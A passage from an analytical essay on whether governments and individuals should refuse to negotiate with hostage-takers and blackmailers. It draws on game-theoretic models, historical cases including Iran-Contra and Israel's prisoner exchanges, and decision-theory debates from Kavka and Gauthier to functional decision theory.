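Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, described the order of moves in the 1988 model. The government first decides how much to spend on security, and more spending makes a kidnapping more likely to fail before the terrorists take any hostages. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions, and attack if their expected payoff is positive. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

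The government makes its pledge without knowing whom the terrorists will seize, so it doesn't know how much it will lose by refusing. If they seize someone important enough, the government may lose more by refusing than by conceding, and it will regret the pledge.

Suppose a kidnapping fails half the time, and the terrorists lose 5 when it fails. When it succeeds, they gain 10 if the government concedes and nothing if it refuses. If they are sure the government will refuse, an attack is worth −2.5 to them, so they don't attack. They attack only if they think the chance of a concession after a successful kidnapping is above one half.

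If a refusal still brings the attackers publicity worth 6, an attack is worth 0.5 to them even when they are certain of getting no concession. A pledge to refuse therefore does not stop them, even if they fully believe it. The government can still deter them by spending enough more on security to raise an attack's chance of failure above 6 in 11.

According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge is effective in Lapan and Sandler's model under four conditions:

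1. The terrorists believe the pledge.
2. Neither side is uncertain about the payoffs.
3. The terrorists gain only from concessions, and not from publicity or martyrdom.
4. The government spends enough on security to prevent successful kidnappings.

Sandler and Arce consider all four conditions doubtful in practice. The fourth seems stricter than a pledge should require, since a government that could prevent every kidnapping would have no demands to refuse. With the invented payoffs, preventing half of kidnappings was enough as long as the other conditions held.

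The first two conditions are connected, because terrorists who know that the government will concede for a sufficiently valuable hostage have a reason both to doubt its pledge and to look for such a hostage. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, adds a kind of terrorist who kills the hostages even after a concession. A government that recognizes one has no reason to break its pledge, however many people he is holding, because conceding would not save them. So a threatener who wants a government to break its pledge has to convince it that he will do harm if it refuses and hold back if it concedes.

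### How large a threat a pledge can withstand

Lapan and Sandler also considered how a concession affects a government's reputation over several periods, though Laster notes that they did not analyse this case in detail. In a simple version, suppose that meeting a demand does the target 1 unit of harm, and that the damage to its reputation from breaking its pledge does another 50. Conceding then does 51 units of harm in all, so the target keeps its pledge if refusing would do 40 units of harm, but not if it would do 60.

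These are figures for expected harm, so a target that doubts the threat can hold out against a larger one.

A kidnapper who seizes people at random may not benefit from this limit. If one captive in ten is valuable enough to take the harm above 51, he has a one in ten chance of being paid, which is too low to make an attack worthwhile with the payoffs used earlier. But a kidnapper who can choose his victim will take one of these valuable captives and be sure of a concession, so an attack is worth 2.5 to him.

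The threatener can also demand more. If the harm is 200 and giving in would lose the target a reputation worth 50, the target would still rather give up anything worth less than 150 than refuse. For threats this large, the pledge reduces what the threatener can take by a fixed 50. Once the target has given in, it has no reputation left to lose. Unless it can rebuild its reputation, the next threatener only has to threaten a harm slightly greater than the value of what he demands.

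Secrecy weakens the pledge further. Suppose the target thinks it has a four-in-five chance of hiding a payment. The expected loss of reputation is then only 10, and the pledge fails at a harm of 11. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly traded arms to Iran for the release of Americans held in Lebanon. Sandler and Arce name three who were released this way, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. The payment was hidden from the American public, but the people best placed to kidnap again knew about it. In the autumn of 1986, kidnappers in Beirut seized three more Americans.

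The value of a reputation for refusing threats depends on how many threats it prevents, and the evidence is mixed. Brandt and colleagues found that concessions encouraged more kidnappings, but American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy* cites a 2017 study in which citizens of countries that made concessions did not appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. If the 2017 study is right, a government loses little deterrence by making concessions, and one that refuses only for the sake of deterrence will give in to fairly modest threats.

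Voters can also press a government either to keep the rule or to break it. Hyatt (2016), in *Granting Concessions and Paying Ransoms to Terrorists*, reports a 2014 Gallup poll in which 43 per cent of Americans thought it more important to bring prisoners home safely, even by compromising, and 44 per cent to discourage future captures. That year the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for one captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, but made no such deal for the journalist James Foley, whom Islamic State beheaded. Hyatt argues that breaking a rigid rule makes a country look weaker, and recommends dropping the rule and concentrating on punishing the kidnappers.

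A government can also be slow to abandon a pledge it never planned. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) traces the American doctrine to an apparently unprepared answer Richard Nixon gave at a press conference in March 1973, while Palestinian militants were holding hostages in the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. Nixon told reporters that there could be no negotiation with terrorists. The militants killed the Western hostages the next day. Because Nixon spoke after the hostages had been seized, his pledge could only deter later kidnappers. Chatham House says the policy has since become almost impossible to reverse.

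### Israel's prisoner exchanges

Israel officially took the same position as the United States, but Sandler and Arce point out that in May 1974 it was ready to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom militants had seized at Maalot. Its later exchanges show how such a pledge holds up when hostage-takers can choose whom to capture and how many.

| Exchange | Returned to Israel | Prisoners Israel released | Prisoners per captive |
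|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 3 soldiers | 1,150 | about 380 |
| October 2011 | 1 soldier, Gilad Shalit | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| November 2023 | about 80 Israeli hostages | 240 | about 3 |
| January–February 2025 | 33 hostages, 8 of them dead | nearly 2,000 | about 60 |
| October 2025 | the last 20 living hostages | nearly 2,000 | about 100 |

The number of prisoners Israel released per captive did not rise steadily. It was highest in 2011 and lowest in 2023, when Israel released women and teenagers in exchange for hostages who were mostly women and children. This ratio only roughly measures how much Israel conceded, because releasing a man serving several life sentences is a larger concession than releasing a teenager held for throwing stones.

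The number of captives and the range of demands did rise. In the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies took about 250 people into Gaza. That day Saleh al-Arouri, Hamas's deputy leader, said the group held enough captives to free every Palestinian in Israeli prisons. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, notes that in the war that followed Israel also agreed to withdraw from territory it had captured and to let aid into Gaza, which JISS regards as a new and troubling precedent. Since Israel had earlier released a thousand prisoners for one soldier, Hamas had good reason to expect that 250 captives would bring concessions beyond prisoner releases.

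Critics argue that the earlier exchanges helped cause the later kidnappings. According to JISS, Israel's conduct in past hostage crises created a vulnerability that encourages its enemies to take more hostages. *The new hostage paradigm*, an opinion article in JNS, claims that the Shalit exchange emboldened Hamas.

Released prisoners also did harm themselves. Ahmed Yassin, freed in 1985, founded Hamas two years later. Yahya Sinwar, freed in 2011, became its leader in Gaza and planned the 2023 attack. This objection is separate from the one about incentives, because Sinwar would have been free even if the next kidnappers had never heard of the Shalit deal. In terms of the simple model, meeting the demand harmed Israel far more than it seemed to at the time.

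Supporters reply that a state that conscripts its citizens owes them every effort to bring them home, and that soldiers fight better when they trust it to do so. They also object to letting a known person die to protect people nobody has kidnapped yet. The American Security Project raises this objection to the American policy, describing it as "trading real lives for hypothetical ones". Waiting also endangered the hostages. In August 2024, with talks stalled, Israeli troops found the bodies of six hostages whom their captors had recently shot.

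The Mishnah, a Jewish legal code from about 200 CE, forbids a community to ransom captives for more than their value. The Talmud discusses whether the rule is meant to spare the community the expense or to avoid encouraging more captures. The limit depends on the size of the demand rather than the size of the threat, and a community may still pay an ordinary ransom.

None of this shows how many kidnappings a firm policy would have prevented, because Hamas had other reasons to attack in 2023 and Israel never refused for long enough to provide a comparison. The exchanges fit the simple model in one respect, which is that each concession left Israel with less of a reputation to protect. By 2023, the pledge itself can therefore have given Israel very little extra reason to refuse.

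### Whether a good rule makes refusal rational

So far the target has broken its rule because it expected to do better by breaking it. Some philosophers deny that breaking the rule is rational. They argue that if it was rational to adopt the rule, it is rational to keep it.

The modern dispute grew out of nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a nation that can prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill vast numbers of innocent people and save nobody. He concluded that it can be right to form this intention, because it will probably prevent a catastrophe, even though it would be wrong to act on it.

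He also concluded that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. So if the intention is the only way to prevent the attack, he concluded, it may be right for the agent to corrupt itself by becoming the sort of agent that would retaliate.

Flat refusal puts the target in a similar position, because the target wants threateners to believe it would accept a terrible harm but knows that doing so would be a mistake. If the harm would fall on hostages or other third parties, refusing may also wrong them. A target that thinks as clearly as Kavka's good agent can announce that it will refuse but can't sincerely intend to.

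Gauthier (1984) rejected this conclusion in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. He held that an agent should assess a plan as a whole, including what the plan requires if deterrence fails. If the expected benefits outweigh the expected losses, it is rational to form the intention and still rational to act on it after deterrence fails. The agent knowingly accepted that risk in exchange for the protection when it adopted the plan.

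For example, suppose a target with no rule is certain to receive one threat and pay 1. A target known to refuse receives the threat only if the threatener misjudges it, which happens one time in 1,000. If the harm is 500, the refuser loses 0.5 on average, so refusal is the better plan. Gauthier's argument implies that a refuser that does receive the threat should still refuse and lose 500 rather than pay 1.

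Lewis (1984) replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that the value of an intention does not carry over to the act. Someone may do well to acquire a disposition that will lead them to act badly, but the act is still bad. On this view the unlucky target should give in if it can. If it has made itself unable to give in, it chose rationally, but its refusal is still irrational. Lewis also doubted that real deterrence depends on any such intention, because uncertainty about what will happen may be enough to hold an enemy back.

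Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while, so that he no longer responds to threats and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. What the man says and does under the drug's influence is irrational, even though taking it was rational.

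Gauthier later moved closer to his critics' view. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) proposes that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so will leave it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This test still supports keeping many promises. A farmer who helps a neighbour with the harvest, after the neighbour has helped him, is better off than if the two had made no agreement. But under this test, a target that would lose 500 by refusing should give in, because it would have lost only 1 if it had never adopted the rule.

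### The blackmailer who can predict you

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) revived the case for refusal in *Functional Decision Theory*. Causal decision theory, which Lewis helped to develop, recommends the act that will cause the best results from here on. Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other people may already have predicted. Under this theory, the agent should choose the output that gives the best results wherever the procedure is used or predicted, including in the threatener's prediction.

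In one of their cases, a mechanical blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim a million dollars if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program herself. She predicts her victims perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, since $1,000 is less than a million. One who follows functional decision theory refuses, so the blackmailer never starts the program.

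The size of the harm doesn't matter if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because she never threatens a refuser, but it does matter if she has any chance of error. Suppose she demands $1,000 and threatens $1 million in harm. If she misjudges her victims one time in 100, refusers lose an average of $10,000 and payers lose an average of $990. Refusing is the better policy only if she is wrong less than about one time in 1,000. If the harm is a billion dollars, that limit falls to about one time in a million.

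Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) objects that functional decision theory answers the wrong question. In his example, Stormy blackmails Donald over an indiscretion. Donald does better to pay, because exposing her would reveal his secret and hurt them both. He would have been better off if Stormy had known he was the kind of person who would expose her anyway. But she has already blackmailed him, and Schwarz sees no sense in advising Donald to ruin himself on the grounds that such a person would probably not have been blackmailed.

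MacAskill (2019) pressed the objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case that has no blackmailer. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that you can see and that will kill you. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted the opposite, and her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box, since an agent with that policy almost always saves $100. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, because you know that you will die.

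A defender can answer that nearly everyone who follows such a policy ends up $100 richer. This is true, and it is a good reason to want to be someone who follows it before the predictor examines you, but it is a much weaker reason to take the bomb once you see it.

MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether a prediction depends on your decision procedure. A predictor might run a copy of your reasoning, or might just have noticed that people from your town tend to pay. In the second case your reasoning plays no part in the prediction, but the threatener's behaviour could look the same. A target that relies on functional decision theory would have to know which kind of threatener it faced.

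### What the theories recommend when the harm is enormous

The disagreement covers a narrower range of threats than it may seem to. The target in the earlier example would pay 1 if it had no rule, and receives one mistaken threat in 1,000 cases if it has a reputation for refusing. Here we assume that the threat has come despite the rule, and we leave later threats aside.

| View | Harm of 500 | Harm of one million |
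|---|---|---|
| Gauthier (1984) | Refuse | Pay |
| Functional decision theory | Refuse | Pay |
| Gauthier (1994) | Pay | Pay |
| Lewis, Schwarz and MacAskill | Pay | Pay |

At a harm of one million, a rule of refusal loses 1,000 on average, while paying loses 1. Refusal was never the best plan for threats of that size, so neither Gauthier's original argument nor functional decision theory requires the target to keep the rule. The theories differ only for harms between 1 and 1,000, where refusal was the better policy but paying is the better act.

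That range widens if paying would attract more threats, or if threateners make fewer mistakes. It would cover threats of every size only if mistakes, as well as undeterred threats, became rarer at least as fast as threats grow. A theory of rational choice can't establish that mistakes become rarer that quickly.

A target may also have adopted flat refusal without imagining a threat as large as the one it now faces. Gauthier's defence is then weaker, because the target never weighed a loss this large against the protection refusal offers. The defence may still fail if the target says it accepted the risk of any loss, however large. To compare plans, it would have had to estimate that risk, and if the possible harms are unbounded, the estimate might have ruled out refusal.

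What functional decision theory recommends also depends on why the threat was made. If the threatener tried to predict the target's response and got it wrong, the policy of refusing still deterred the threateners who predicted correctly. If he never considered how the target would respond, refusing has no such benefit, and the theory recommends paying whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of paying. As with the boulders, threateners therefore have a reason to appear to have made no prediction. Yudkowsky's mugger, for example, could say that he chose his victim at random.

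For a Pascal's mugging, the harms in the table are expected harms, which depend on the target's credence in the mugger's story. None of these theories determines that credence. If it is low enough, refusing because the story is absurd is consistent with all of them.

### Ways of binding, and what they cost

A target that wants to keep its rule but expects to break it under pressure can try to remove the choice. Eve needed to be able to do this to escape from Satan, but real methods of binding oneself have limits.

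Sandler and Arce suggest a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for officials who break the pledge. In the simple model, a punishment worth 10,000 raises the harm that the pledge can withstand from 51 to 10,051. The punishment has to hurt the people who make the decision, so a fine that the treasury pays to itself would have no effect.

Laws can fail when the stakes are highest, because people are then least willing to enforce them. In 1993 Colombia made it a crime to pay a ransom. The country's Constitutional Court struck down central parts of the law that November, ruling that the state can't punish someone for paying to save a life. Legislatures can also repeal a law, given time, so a ban that takes three months to repeal offers good protection against a threat that expires tomorrow but little against one that expires next year.

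Israel has found it hard to agree on a limit even between crises. In 2008 the defence minister appointed a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to propose rules for future exchanges. The committee waited until Shalit was home to report its findings. It recommended much stricter terms, but successive governments never formally adopted them.

Delegation takes the decision away from the person under pressure. A shop can fit its safe with a time lock and put up a notice that the staff can't open it. A robber who reads the notice has no reason to threaten the cashier, though one who can't read it may shoot her for not opening the safe. The method fails if someone else can pay instead. Hyatt points out that the American policy of 2015 kept the government's no-concessions rule but allowed families to pay ransoms, so a kidnapper who believed the government's pledge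 could still hope to collect from the parents.

A government can deal with the other payers by cutting off their money. Since 1991 Italian law has required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's close relatives. Kidnapping for ransom declined in the following years, though the police also became better at catching the gangs, and some families borrowed from friends or didn't report the crime. In 2015 Britain made it an offence for insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists. Measures like these work only against demands for money. Hamas wanted prisoners released, and freezing a bank account would not deter the mugger who wants to control the target's decisions.

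All these methods lead to the greatest losses when the threat is genuine and the threatener ignores the binding. A target that could have paid 1 to avert a harm of a million loses the million. A frozen account also can't be used in emergencies that involve no threatener, such as a meteor that five dollars might help deflect.

The target could write in an exception for very large threats, but someone must then decide when it applies, and a threatener will try to convince that person that it does. As a compromise, the target could require a second person to approve any payment after a fixed delay. This gives the target time to check the threat and makes the target harder to frighten into paying. But a kidnapper with a real deadline may kill his hostage while the two people are still deciding.
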